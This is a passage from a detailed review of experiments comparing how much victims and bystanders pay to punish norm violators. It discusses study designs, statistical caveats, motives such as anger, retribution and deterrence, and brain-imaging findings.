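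It is unclear why the Heidelberg bystanders were so much harsher. They had more money to spend than the Zurich bystanders, but the Heidelberg victims also had more money than the Zurich victims and spent slightly less. With 22 participants, chance is a reasonable explanation.

Goeschl and Jarke were mainly interested in what happens when finding out who broke the norm is expensive. The other 112 participants had to pay a fee to treat a defector differently from a cooperator. The fee was 5 points for 66 of them and 10 points for 46. Participants who didn't pay could still punish, but had to assign the same punishment whatever the other player had done.

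Victims might be more willing than bystanders to pay to punish a violator, because they have a personal interest in retaliating. The reverse might be true if Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator is right and people with no stake in a dispute take more care to be fair.

| Fee | Victims' average spending on a defector | Bystanders' average spending on a defector | Share of victims who punish | Share of bystanders who punish |
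|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 32% | 36% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 26% | 41% |

The bystander columns refer to defectors whose partner had cooperated.

Punishment fell sharply in both roles once players had to pay for information, and neither role punished enough to make defecting unprofitable. With a fee of 10, bystanders punished more often and spent more than victims, an apparent reversal of the gap between the roles. But bystanders also spent more on punishing cooperators, 1.5 points against the victims' 0.3. Victims spent about 1.5 points more on punishing defectors than cooperators, and bystanders about 1.3 points more, so the two roles gave people almost the same incentive to cooperate.

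Across the two fee levels, 20 of the 112 participants paid the fee to target their punishment as victims, and 19 did as bystanders. More participants punished blindly as bystanders (26) than as victims (14), while 67 did not punish at all as bystanders, compared with 78 as victims. Bystanders were evidently no more careful than victims, which counts against the idea of the impartial spectator. Some of them were willing to pay to hurt a stranger without knowing whether he had done anything wrong.

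A study that records only the punishment of offenders will count indiscriminate punishment as norm enforcement, which can distort the measured gap between victims and bystanders. Correcting for this makes little difference in the Zurich prisoner's dilemma, because victims and bystanders spent almost the same amount on punishing cooperators, an average of 0.67 and 0.59 points respectively.

### Public goods and the scale problem

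In a public goods game, a bystander has to come from another group. The bystander then has several possible targets, which may be more or fewer than a victim has.

In a repeated public goods game that Carpenter and Matthews published in 2009, bystanders spent an average of 0.67 points on punishment and victims spent 0.50, which appears to reverse the usual gap, in which victims punish more. Zhou and colleagues object that the two averages are not on the same scale, because in groups of four a victim could punish the three other members of his own group, but a bystander could punish all four members of another group.

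If the figures are each person's total spending, dividing them by the number of possible targets gives 0.17 points per target in both roles (0.67 / 4 and 0.50 / 3), so the reversal disappears. But dividing is only correct if people decide separately about each target. Someone who sets aside a fixed sum for punishment would spend the same with three targets or four, and for him the original comparison would be fair. Participants in that experiment also acted as victims and bystanders at the same time, so their spending in one role may have affected their spending in the other.

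To avoid both problems, Zhou and colleagues had each participant punish in only one role and gave every punisher at most three targets. They recruited 60 graduate students in Shenzhen, 36 for the victim condition and 24 for the bystander condition. The students played 20 rounds in groups of four, which the computer reshuffled after each round. In each round, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to the group's fund. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Punishers paid 1 token for every 3 they removed from a target.

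In the bystander condition, the computer numbered the groups, and each group could punish only members of the next one. Every player also had a number within his group and could not punish the player with the same number in the next group, which left him three targets, as many as a victim had. Bystanders saw what members of the next group had contributed, but not the individual contributions in their own.

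The gap reversed, with bystanders spending an average of 1.6 tokens per round on punishment and victims spending 0.9. Bystanders punished in 25.9% of their opportunities and victims in 19.9%. The difference was larger for punishment aimed at free-riders, on which bystanders spent an average of 2.92 tokens per act and victims 1.35.

The averages understate the reversal. The bystanders' average of 1.6 appears to include members of the last group, who had nobody to punish. Without them, it rises to about 1.9, twice the victims' average.

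Bystanders also increased their spending more steeply with the size of the offence. For each token by which the target had contributed less than the punisher, bystanders who punished spent another 0.22 tokens and victims who punished spent another 0.10. Contributions were higher under bystander punishment too, at 9.8 tokens per round compared with 6.4 under victim punishment.

In both conditions, about 27% of punishments were *antisocial*, meaning they targeted someone who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Bystanders spent less than victims on each of these punishments, 1.18 tokens compared with 1.80.

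Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to anger. A bystander in their game had experienced free-riding in his own group, could do nothing about it, and then saw the same thing happen to others. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation with an online questionnaire. Some people imagined that a thief had stolen $1,000 from them and chose his prison sentence. Others imagined that they could not punish the thief who had robbed them, and chose a sentence for a second thief who had robbed someone else. The second group reported stronger emotions and chose heavier sentences. The thefts were hypothetical, and the researchers accept that their explanation of the game is only a conjecture.

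They also use it to explain why their result differs from Fehr and Fischbacher's, whose bystanders they describe as pure outsiders with no such experience. That description fits the two Zurich experiments in which only bystanders could punish, but not the two that measured the gap between victims and bystanders. In those two, the bystanders had themselves received a dictator's transfer or played a prisoner's dilemma, and they still punished much less than victims did. In the dictator game, bystanders whose own dictator had been stingy did not punish the other dictator significantly more. A bad experience without the chance to retaliate therefore can't be enough to reverse the gap, though it may contribute when it is repeated over 20 rounds.

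The evidence for the reversal is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. The bystander condition had six groups of four, so all 24 people were probably in a single session. The computer reshuffled the groups every round, and anyone who met a harsh punisher early might have behaved differently afterward. Zhou and colleagues' test of average spending (p = 0.025) treats the 24 people as independent, but the session is closer to one observation than to 24.

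The two conditions are also hard to compare because participants responded to what others had actually contributed, and contributions differed between them. The strategy method would have shown both kinds of punisher the same offences. Without it, the comparison relies on statistical adjustment for differences in the offences.

### The size and stability of the gap

| Experiment | Share who punish: victims / bystanders | Average spending: victims / bystanders | Bystanders' spending as a share of victims' |
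|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Fischbacher, dictator game | 74% / 61% | 4.5 / 2.1 per 10 points held back | 46% |
| Fehr and Fischbacher, prisoner's dilemma | 67% / 59% | 8.4 / 3.1 | 37% |
| Leibbrandt and López-Pérez, ten games | 60% / 54% | about equal | about 100% |
| Goeschl and Jarke, no fee | 73% / 73% | 7.6 / 6.0 | 79% |
| Zhou and colleagues, public goods game | 38% / 41% per round | 0.9 / 1.6 per round | 178% |

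Victims and bystanders punish at fairly similar rates. Victims punished at most 13 percentage points more often than bystanders, and in Shenzhen they punished slightly less often. The finding that bystanders will pay to punish on a stranger's behalf is therefore more reliable than any particular gap between the two roles.

Spending varies much more, with bystanders spending between about a third of what victims do and nearly twice as much. Two laboratories ran almost the same prisoner's dilemma experiment, and nearly all of the variation came from the bystanders. A single bystander made defecting unprofitable in Heidelberg but not in Zurich, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that bystanders alone can or cannot sustain a norm.

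A reasonable estimate is that bystanders spend about half as much on punishment as victims do in one-shot games between two people. Across the two prisoner's dilemmas, weighted by number of participants, victims spent an average of 8.1 points and bystanders 4.0, and the ratio in the Zurich dictator game was similar. The estimate depends heavily on results from one laboratory, and it doesn't extend to repeated games in larger groups, where the experiment that equalized the number of targets found the opposite.

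## Experiments in which the gap widens, closes or reverses

The estimate that bystanders spend about half as much on punishment as victims do comes from experiments in which researchers showed each bystander an offence, gave him money and asked how much of it he would spend to make the offender poorer. The gap changed when other researchers changed what victims and bystanders could do. It widened when bystanders were not openly invited to punish, because they then did almost nothing on behalf of strangers. It reversed when victims could be compensated for their losses, because they preferred that to punishing.

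### Punishment without an invitation

Participants in an experiment try to work out what they are there to do. If someone's only decision is whether to reduce a selfish stranger's payoff, he may conclude that the researchers expect him to do it, or that doing nothing would make him look indifferent. Psychologists call such cues *experimental demand*. Neutral wording such as "deduction points" removes the moral language, but the participant can still see that deducting points is the only thing he can do.

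Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough questioned the evidence for punishment by bystanders in *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013). In some well-known experiments, they point out, the offender had harmed the punisher as well as other people, so the punishment could have been revenge. In similar experiments that ruled out revenge, people spent little on punishment. Games with a true bystander also rule out revenge, but many bystanders in those games pay to punish, so something about the games might lead them to do it.

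Their own experiment separated the offence from the punishment by having the bystander meet the offender in a different interaction. According to Jordan and colleagues, bystanders then reported envy but not anger, and did not punish significantly, whether or not they had as much money as the offender. People who only read a description of a bystander game predicted more anger and punishment than real bystanders had shown. People's idea of how a decent observer ought to react is evidently harsher than how observers do react.

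Pedersen and McCullough worked with William McAuliffe (not Katherine McAuliffe, who worked with Jordan) on five experiments, published in 2018, that replaced the game with an *aggression paradigm*. In this type of experiment, a participant is provoked and then given a chance to hurt the person responsible, usually under cover of another task. In a typical version, he chooses how loud a burst of noise the other person hears after losing a test of reaction speed. He has to choose a setting, but he can choose a mild one without seeming to refuse to take part.

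The offence in the five experiments was an insult from a stranger. Some participants received the insult themselves, some saw a friend receive it, and some saw another stranger receive it.

| Victim of the insult | Participant's anger | Punishment of the insulter |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Clear | Clear |
| The participant's friend | Weaker | Weaker |
| A stranger | Modest | None, with one exception |

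Pedersen and colleagues also combined the results of several experiments in a meta-analysis. They consider the evidence robust that victims punish and that people do not punish on a stranger's behalf. People did punish for a stranger in one experiment, and the researchers think those participants may have wanted to avoid the disapproval of other bystanders.

Neither the friend nor the unconnected observer was insulted, so both are bystanders, but only the friend punished. Economic games pair anonymous strangers, so if the aggression results carry over to these games, bystanders should spend nothing on punishment and the gap should be as wide as possible.

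Demand distorts the measured gap only if it affects the two roles unequally. In the Zurich prisoner's dilemma, victims spent 8.4 points and bystanders 3.1, a gap of 5.3. If demand accounted for everything the bystanders spent and nothing the victims spent, the true gap would be 8.4. If it added 3.1 points in both roles, the true gap would still be 5.3, although the experiment would have overstated punishment by victims as well as bystanders.

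Unequal demand is more plausible. An angry victim has his own reason to punish, whereas a bystander who feels little looks for cues about what to do. The Heidelberg experiment fits this, since more participants punished blindly as bystanders than as victims. But in Zurich, bystanders punished stingy dictators far more than fair ones, and punished defectors more harshly for exploiting a cooperator. Someone who spent points merely because the researchers had offered the chance would have no reason to make these distinctions. Demand can at most explain why bystanders spend anything, while their own ideas about fairness determine whom they punish.

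The aggression experiments may also err in the other direction, by understating bystanders' willingness to punish. Anyone can see what the recipient of a stingy dictator has lost, but an observer cannot easily tell how much an insult hurt, or whether the target cares. By removing the suggestion that punishment was expected, the researchers may also have removed the suggestion that it was allowed, so an indignant bystander might still have thought the quarrel was none of his business.

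Pedersen and colleagues' alternative explanation is that people punish in games to appear concerned about norms. If so, bystanders' punishment is still relevant outside the laboratory, where people are also often watched and the wish to look principled may be enough to make them act. But the explanation undermines the claim that bystanders punish when they have nothing to gain, which the games were made anonymous to test.

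### Envy and advance planning

Jordan and colleagues tested whether people in the bystander game punish because they envy a richer dictator, and whether those who decide by the strategy method misjudge how angry they would be.

Their first experiment varied how much money the bystander had and when he decided whether to punish. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, and 323 bystanders passed a test of the rules. A dictator with 50 cents gave the recipient either 25 cents or nothing. The bystander had either 25 or 50 cents and could spend up to 10 cents on punishment, with each cent taking 3 cents from the dictator. Half the bystanders responded to the dictator's actual choice, and the other half decided in advance.

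Bystanders spent an average of 2.08 cents on punishing a selfish dictator and 0.21 on a fair one. Neither change made a significant difference to how much they spent on the selfish dictator:

| Average cents spent on a selfish dictator | Bystander had 25 cents | Bystander had 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Responded to the actual choice | 2.33 | 1.63 |
| Decided in advance | 2.32 | 1.94 |

The bystanders with 25 cents noticed that they were worse off, rating their envy about 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with 50 cents did. Deciding in advance also raised envy, by about 0.8 points, so some of the envy people report in such games may come from this method.

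Bystanders with less money spent about 0.5 cents more, a difference that is not significant but may still be real. The uncertainty around that figure runs from roughly 0.4 cents less to 1.4 cents more. Bystanders with 50 cents spent about 1.8 cents on average, so the result is compatible with envy raising punishment by three-quarters. The 10-cent cap on spending also makes an effect harder to detect, because 44% of the bystanders who punished spent the full amount and could not have spent more.

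Jordan and colleagues saw another possible flaw. A bystander with less money may be more envious but also less willing to spend, and the two effects could cancel out. Their second experiment, with 153 bystanders, therefore varied the dictator's wealth as well. Bystanders spent an average of 3.67 cents punishing the most selfish dictators when both players started with a dollar, and 3.46 cents when both started with 50 cents. Doubling both players' money evidently made little difference, which is evidence against the cancelling explanation. Bystanders who had 50 cents when the dictator had a dollar were more envious, but spent only 2.70 cents.

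That last difference could be due to chance, but it runs against the envy explanation. The uncertainty allows for an increase of at most about 0.8 cents, less than a quarter of what bystanders spent when they were as rich as the dictator. Envy may play some part, but it is unlikely to be the main reason bystanders punish.

Angrier participants did spend more on punishment, about 0.8 cents more for each extra point on the seven-point anger scale in the first experiment and about 0.9 cents more in the second. Jordan and colleagues caution that this does not show that anger causes punishment. In the first experiment, bystanders rated their anger after deciding how much to spend, so some may have reported feelings that justified the decision. A bystander who punishes to look principled has the same motive to say he is angry.

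The two experiments therefore answer part of the criticism, because they show that bystanders still pay to punish when they have no one to envy and that planning in advance does not create their punishment. But every bystander in both experiments saw a screen designed to ask how much he would pay to reduce someone else's bonus, so the results do not answer the demand objection.

Only 95 of the 258 bystanders who made a decision about a selfish dictator were fairly confident that the other players were real. Among these 95, the timing of the decision made no significant difference either. But bystanders who doubt that the other players are real may treat the question as a survey about right and wrong, and giving the respectable answer costs them at most 10 cents.

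### When victims can get their money back

A victim in a standard punishment game can make the offender poorer, but he cannot recover what he lost. Oriel FeldmanHall, Jay Van Bavel, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues at New York University added that possibility to a version of the ultimatum game, which PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014) describes. Player A proposes how to divide $10 with Player B, who then has five possible responses. If A offers $1 and keeps $9, they lead to these payoffs:

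| Response | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $9 | $1 |
| Punish | Less than $9 | $1 |
| Split equally | $5 | $5 |
| Compensate | $9 | $9 |
| Reverse | $1 | $9 |

After a $9/$1 offer, compensating and reversing both give B $9, so a victim who wants to hurt A can take $8 from him at no cost by reversing the split instead of asking for compensation. In the first set of experiments, with more than 100 participants, victims still chose compensation more often than either punishing or reversing, even after such an offer.

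The researchers then asked a third person, Player C, to choose on B's behalf. C's choice affected the earnings of A and B but not C's own. After unfair offers, people in this role chose to reverse the split significantly more often than victims had. In a final series with more than 500 participants, the same people took both roles, and the same difference appeared. As victims, they preferred compensation however unfair the offer, but when deciding for someone else they chose the harshest option.

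Reversing both punishes A and helps B, so this doesn't show that bystanders prefer punishment to helping the victim. But C could have given B the same $9 by compensating him, so reversing instead only adds A's loss. On that choice alone, the bystanders were more punitive than the victims.

Inequity aversion explains the victims' choice. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, compensation leaves B with $9 and no inequality, a score of 9, while reversing leaves him $8 ahead of A, a score of 9 − 8β. B will therefore compensate if he minds being ahead at all. The formula cannot explain why C would prefer to reverse. C compares his payoff with A's and B's, and his discomfort grows linearly with each difference. Replacing payoffs of $1 and $9 with two payoffs of $5 can never make him more uncomfortable, so he should like an equal split at least as much as a reversal. People who prefer to reverse must care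 about something the formula leaves out, such as what A deserves.

This reversed gap differs from the gap in the standard games in two ways, and either might account for it.

Giving victims options other than punishment can change the gap. In a standard game, a victim who dislikes having less than the offender can only reduce the difference by lowering the offender's payoff. If he can be compensated for his loss, he no longer needs to. *Why we don't always punish*, a 2019 study of a similar game, varied how much compensation victims could get after the most unfair offers, in which A kept 90 cents and offered 10. When little compensation was available, victims mostly chose the harshest punishment, which also paid them the most. When they could be compensated in full, the share who chose punishment fell by almost 50 percentage points, so much of the apparent preference for punishment was a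 way to get money.

Bystanders' punishment also depends on the options they have. In the six experiments of *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment* (2018), which used the dictator game, bystanders generally preferred compensating the recipient to punishing the dictator. More of them punished when they could not compensate. Some bystanders who punish in a standard game may therefore want to do something about an injustice and have no other way to do it. This supports a milder form of the demand objection, in which bystanders are genuinely concerned for the victim but punish because of the design.

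The other difference is that C paid nothing. In the standard games, a bystander has to be indignant enough to spend his own money, but a bystander who decides for free needs only a slight preference for seeing A lose. The six dictator-game experiments, where bystanders could keep the money instead, suggest that paying matters. When the researchers made punishment more powerful, fewer bystanders chose to compensate, but those who stopped mostly kept the money instead of switching to punishment.

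Free punishment cannot be the whole explanation, because victims could also reverse the split for free. They may have held back because reversing it gave them the larger share and left A almost nothing, which can look greedy. C did not face this problem because he gained nothing from either choice. C may also have misjudged what B wanted, perhaps by assuming that a wronged person wants the offender to suffer. Van Bavel remarks that the third parties' decisions were at odds with victims' wishes.

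The usual gap reappears when punishment costs money. Mirre Stallen and colleagues had 55 men play three variants of a game about theft while in a brain scanner. A "taker" and a "partner" each started with 200 chips, which they could later exchange for money, according to Rotterdam School of Management. Participants spent more chips punishing a taker who had robbed them than one they had only seen rob someone else, according to MDLinx's *This is your brain on injustice*. Twenty-eight of the men had taken oxytocin, a hormone that strengthened punishment of the more serious thefts in this experiment, so the size of the gap may not apply to people in general.

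Some AI language models also punish more as bystanders than as victims, and whether punishing costs them anything matters as much for them as it does in the New York experiments.

### How much of the ordinary gap survives

The ordinary gap is in how much people will pay to hurt an offender when they have no other way to respond. The New York reversal does not contradict it, because that experiment involved free sanctions chosen from a longer list. If the results of the aggression experiments extend to money, they imply that the ordinary gap is too small. Of the experiments so far, only the public goods experiment in Shenzhen reversed the gap when people had to pay to punish, and its design had other weaknesses.

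The ordinary gap is harder to interpret. A victim who spends 8 points on punishment in a prisoner's dilemma might have spent none if he could have recovered his loss, and a bystander who spends 3 might have sent them to the victim if given the option. The gap would then reflect differences in both how much people want offenders to suffer and how well punishment substitutes for something else they want.

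A single experiment could separate the explanations for the New York reversal. It would randomly assign people to eight groups, varying whether they are victims or bystanders, whether they have to pay for the offender's loss, and whether full compensation is available. If bystanders are harsher only because punishing is free for them, the reversal should disappear whenever people have to pay, even with compensation available. If victims are milder only because they can be fully compensated, it should disappear whenever compensation is unavailable, even when punishment is free.

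Testing for demand would require a further change, because all eight groups would still be asked about punishment. Bystanders could be allowed to spend their money on something unrelated to the offence, such as a small gamble or a gift to charity. Those who punished only because they needed something to do would then have an alternative. If bystanders' spending on punishment fell much further than victims', the games in the previous section would have understated the gap.

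## Evidence on motives: anger, deterrence and getting even

A victim who pays more than a bystander to punish the same offender may be angrier or more eager to teach the offender a lesson. The amounts alone don't show which. To find out, researchers have varied what punishment can achieve and tried to gauge people's feelings with questionnaires, measures of bodily arousal and brain scans.

### Anger, indignation and traded favors

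The social theorist Jon Elster describes anger as a response to someone who harms one's interests, and indignation as a response to someone who also breaks a norm. In an experiment published in 2012, Carpenter and Matthews drew on this distinction to conjecture that victims punish out of anger and bystanders out of indignation. They also considered group reciprocity, in which members of two groups trade favors by punishing each other's free-riders.

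In one experiment, 200 people recruited at Middlebury College played a public goods game in sessions of two groups of four. Each player received 25 units and chose how many to contribute, and each unit contributed paid half a unit to every member of the contributor's group. Free-riding in one group did not reduce the other group's earnings, so the other group's members were bystanders. Each unit spent on punishment took 2 units from the target. The players played only once, so they could not punish in order to raise later contributions.

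Forty people played without punishment. The other 160 could all punish members of their own group. Each row of the table covers 40 of them, and the rows differ in who could also punish outsiders.

| Who could punish outsiders | Victims who punished | Bystanders who punished | Victims' average spending | Bystanders' average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | – | 2.05 | – |
| One group only | 33% | 10% | 1.40 | 0.20 |
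| Both groups, at the same time | 30% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Both groups, one after the other | 43% | 38% | 1.23 | 1.18 |

When only one group could punish outsiders, the other group could not reciprocate, so Carpenter and Matthews attribute that punishment to indignation alone. Only 10% of the bystanders punished, compared with about 60% of the Zurich bystanders who faced a selfish dictator. The design also weakened experimental demand, because everyone was a contributor first and anyone who wanted to punish could do so within their own group. The low figure is roughly what critics of the Zurich games would expect.

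Only one group in each of five sessions at Middlebury could punish outsiders, so the 10% is two people out of 20, who spent about 4 units between them. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to about 30%. The comparison with Zurich is also uneven. The Zurich bystanders all said how they would respond to a dictator who gave nothing, whereas the Middlebury bystanders saw what four outsiders had actually contributed, and some may have had little to object to. Punishment was also weaker at Middlebury, where each unit spent took 2 units from the target instead of 3.

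Bystanders punished three times as often when both groups could punish as when only one could, and the gap between bystanders and victims narrowed sharply. A victim had three possible targets and a bystander four, so spending per target is the fairer comparison. Per target, bystanders spent about a tenth as much as victims when only one group could punish outsiders, 63% as much when both groups chose at the same time, and 72% as much when one group chose after seeing how much the other had spent.

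Carpenter and Matthews take the increase as evidence of reciprocity, but the direct evidence that people returned favors is weak. When the groups took turns, the amount a person spent on punishing outsiders was not correlated with what the other group had spent. A positive correlation appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the target's contribution and the punisher's background, and it was significant only at the 10% level. Punishment would also be an odd favor to return, because the contributions had already been made and an outsider's punishment gave the victims nothing but satisfaction. Perhaps people were instead reluctant to use a power that the other group lacked.

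The threat of indignation alone did little to discourage free-riding. Contributions averaged 12.4 units when only victims could punish and 12.7 when one group could also punish outsiders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged 14.5 when both groups could punish in turn. Players had expected more spending on punishment when the groups took turns. Asked beforehand how much others would spend to punish someone who contributed nothing, they guessed 4.9 units in that case and 3.5 when only victims could punish.

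Victims punished less when outsiders could also punish, although Carpenter and Matthews had predicted that they would punish as much as before. They reasoned that angry people would not hold back just because someone else might act. The result counts against anger as a fixed urge to strike back, but it is consistent with victims wanting the offender to suffer and not much minding who does the punishing.

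Victims punished people who contributed less than average and, to a lesser extent, people who contributed more, while bystanders mostly punished low contributors. When only victims could punish, about 13% of their spending went to punishing players who had given 20 units or more. Carpenter and Matthews conclude that victims enforce conformity while bystanders promote contributions. In the Shenzhen experiment, however, antisocial punishment made up as large a share of bystanders' punishments as of victims', which fits this conclusion poorly.

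### Punishment the offender never learns of

In an anonymous game played once, people can't punish for their own future gain, but they may still punish to deter. A dictator who learns that a stranger took 40 of his points may be more generous to someone else next week. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, 2014) ruled out deterrence in some cases by hiding the punishment from the offender.

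The game had three players whether the punisher was a victim or a bystander. The punisher and another player each had 5 Swiss francs, which they could entrust to the third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money by a number between 2 and 6, and the trustee could then return none of it, a quarter or a half. With a multiplier of 4, for example, 5 francs became 20, and the trustee could return 0, 5 or 10.

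When the punisher was the victim, the trustee chose how much to return to him, and a computer set the other player's return. When the punisher was the bystander, the trustee chose the other player's return, and the computer set the punisher's. The punisher then received another 5 francs, and every 10 centimes he spent on punishment took 20 centimes from the trustee.

This design solves a problem that the others left open, because the computer could leave the bystander as poor as the victim without the trustee having chosen that outcome. The game had three players whether the punisher was a victim or a bystander, so the number of players cannot explain a gap in punishment either.

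In games with *open* punishment, the trustee learned by letter whether the punisher had punished him and by how much. In games with *hidden* punishment, he lost the money but never found out. He could not work it out from his final payment, because Crockett and colleagues did not tell him how much he had received or what the computer had returned. Punishers had to pass a quiz on the difference between open and hidden punishment. Someone who pays for hidden punishment cannot be trying to teach the trustee anything, so his spending on it reflects *retribution*, the wish to make an offender worse off because of what he did.

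The punisher might also be envious of the trustee, or spiteful. To test for these motives, the computer chose both players' returns in a further set of games, so the trustee was not responsible for them. Each motive predicts a different pattern of responses to low and generous returns.

| Motive | Open punishment | Hidden punishment | Computer chose the returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More for low returns | No difference | No difference |
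| Retribution | More for low returns | More for low returns | No difference |
| Inequity aversion or spite | More for low returns | More for low returns | More for low returns |

The punishers were 111 men with an average age of 23, who each played 54 games against different people. One randomly chosen game determined the payment, so every decision could cost real money. The experimenters had collected the other players' choices beforehand, so they could show all the punishers the same games without deceiving anyone.

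Bystanders punished less often than victims and spent less on punishment. Victims punished trustees more heavily for returning nothing than for returning a quarter or a half, even when the punishment was hidden from the trustee. Bystanders did the same, although the difference in how much they spent was borderline (p = 0.052). Both roles punished more when the trustee would find out, and for unfair trustees this increase was no larger among bystanders than among victims.

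The difference lay in retribution. When the computer had returned nothing, victims and bystanders spent similar amounts on hidden punishment. When the trustee had chosen to return nothing, both spent more, and the increase was larger for victims (p = 0.033). If the motives simply add up, the gap has three parts:

G = (I2 − I3) + (R2 − R3) + (C2 − C3)

where 2 stands for victims and 3 for bystanders. I is hidden punishment after the computer's choice, R is the additional hidden punishment when the trustee chose, and C is the further increase when the trustee will find out. Crockett and colleagues found no significant difference between the roles in I or C, which leaves R. They conclude that personal suffering increases the demand for retribution but not for communicating the norm.

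This is the best evidence that the payoff structure does not produce the whole gap. The two roles had matching payoffs, so inequity aversion would not lead victims to punish more than bystanders. But two statistically insignificant differences do not prove that I and C are equal across the roles. C is also an uncertain measure of deterrence. Crockett and colleagues point out that a punisher may want the offender to know about the punishment because knowing hurts him more, in which case part of C is also retribution.

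Bystanders' readiness to pay for hidden punishment seems hard to reconcile with the two people out of 20 at Middlebury. Money may explain some of the difference, because the Zurich punishers received a fresh 5 francs just before deciding, while the Middlebury players had to spend what they had earned in the game. The Zurich punishers also made 54 decisions that differed in only a few details, and people who notice what changes may feel they ought to respond to it.

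### Reported and measured emotion

After the games, Crockett and colleagues asked the punishers about their motives. On a five-point scale, the punishers rated deterrence at 3.06 and retribution at 1.75 on average, although they had just paid for hidden punishment, which could not deter anyone. Those who rated deterrence higher spent more on open than on hidden punishment (a correlation of 0.42), but ratings of retribution were unrelated to spending on it (0.02). People either don't recognize a wish for revenge in themselves or don't like to admit it.

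Questionnaires are a weak basis for deciding how much of the gap between victims' and bystanders' punishment comes from anger. Jordan and colleagues' angrier bystanders did pay more to punish, but anger on a stranger's behalf is respectable to report. A victim who wants to get even has more reason to hide that motive, so self-reports could understate the difference between the roles.

In *Are irrational reactions to unfairness truly emotionally-driven?*, Civai, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2010) measured bodily arousal, which is hard to disguise, while people responded to ultimatum offers made to themselves or to someone else. People refused unfair offers in both cases, but their arousal rose only when they refused offers made to themselves. The researchers therefore doubt that negative emotion is the critical cause of refusals. That doubt seems justified for third parties, although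 refusing cost them nothing, so mild disapproval may have been enough. For victims, the result is consistent with anger either causing the refusals or merely accompanying them.

Experiments that change people's emotions can show more directly how emotions affect punishment. In one such experiment, reported in *Acute stress during witnessing injustice shifts third-party interventions*, acute stress made bystanders less willing to punish the offender and more willing to help the victim, and it reduced the severity of their punishments. So agitation does not automatically make people punitive, though stress is not the same as anger.

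*Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* describes another experiment, this one on victims. The researchers varied whether victims felt empathy for the offender, then showed them how a third party had dealt with him. When the third party punished him fully, reported anger fell by 4.2 points among victims without empathy and by 1.9 among those with it. When he went unpunished, it fell by about 0.3 in both groups. A victim's anger can evidently subside when someone else does the punishing, which may help explain why the Middlebury victims punished less when outsiders could join in.

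Neither experiment changed the emotions of both victims and bystanders, which a test of the anger explanation requires. If victims punish more because they are angrier, making bystanders equally angry should close the gap in punishment, and calming victims should narrow it.

### What brain scans add

Civai, Huijsmans and Sanfey (2019), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms of reactions to second- and third-party justice violations*, scanned the brains of 38 people in the Netherlands while they played a version of the theft game that Stallen and colleagues had used. Another player could take up to 100 of the 200 chips belonging to the participant or to a third player, and the participant could remove 3 of the taker's chips for each chip he spent. Participants punished more often and spent more when they were the victims.

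The anterior insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex responded more to unfair than to fair divisions. Researchers associate the first with sensitivity to unfairness and the second with norm compliance and self-control. Both responses were about the same whether the participant or someone else had lost the chips. When participants then chose what to do, victims had more activity than bystanders in the striatum, part of the brain's reward system, and in midline areas that other studies link to thinking about oneself.

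The striatal activity did not depend on whether victims chose to punish, so it doesn't clearly show that victims enjoy revenge more than bystanders do, even if both notice the injustice equally. Civai and colleagues think the activity may reflect how much the situation matters to the person. They also acknowledge that the timing was flawed, because victims always had the same two options and could have decided early, while bystanders had to wait to see whether they could punish, compensate or do either.

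Civai and colleagues draw on two overviews for background, both of which treat bystanders' punishment as an extension of victims'. They call these meta-analyses, but both are reviews that discuss results without pooling the data. *Brain responses to social punishment* (Zinchenko, 2019) pooled data from 17 articles with 383 participants, but there were too few studies to analyze victims' and bystanders' punishment separately.

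In *The Emerging Neuroscience of Social Punishment* (2020), Bellucci, Camilleri and colleagues found that punishing as a victim and punishing as a bystander both engage the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula on both sides of the brain. Victims' punishment relied more on the insula, which they class as an emotional region, and bystanders' more on the temporoparietal junction, which helps people work out what others think and intend. This fits the idea that a victim feels the offence while a bystander has to interpret it. But the difference in insula activity conflicts with the equal insula response that Civai and colleagues found when people saw an unfair division.

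Even consistent brain-imaging results would not reveal motives, because each brain region is active in many states of mind. Suppose the insula becomes active in 80% of tasks that make people angry and 40% of tasks that don't, and that half of all tasks make people angry. Observing insula activity then raises the probability of anger from 50% to only 67%, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) is two-thirds. The actual percentages are unknown, but a region's activity is weak evidence of a particular motive whenever the region responds to several states of mind.

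The insula responds to several things. *Strengths of social ties modulate brain computations for third-party punishment* reports that activity in bystanders' insula and anterior cingulate cortex rose with inequity aversion, so the same signal can support a rival account. Striatum activity is also hard to interpret. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* describes an experiment in which people with stronger activity in this reward area paid more to punish free-riders. But in *Helping or punishing strangers* (Hu, Strang and Weber, 2015), the striatum was active both in bystanders who punished an offender and in those who helped the victim, with no significant difference. Crockett and colleagues add that the striatum also responds to distant rewards, such as a future with fewer offenders, and sometimes to unpleasant events.

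Boccadoro, Wagels and colleagues (2021), in *A meta‐analysis on shared and distinct neural correlates of the decision‐making*, looked for anger differently, by comparing two kinds of punishment by victims. They pooled 24 studies of the ultimatum game, in which refusing an offer costs money, and 19 studies of retaliation, mostly aggression tasks in which retaliating costs nothing, with 1,351 participants in total. Ultimatum games activated the insula and several frontal regions. Retaliation consistently activated only one cluster, further back in the cingulate cortex, which ultimatum games did not activate. If refusing an unfair offer were simply retaliation, the patterns should have overlapped more. But the tasks also differ in cost, provocation and what participants have to do, and Boccadoro and colleagues accept that the line between altruistic and retaliatory punishment is partly artificial.

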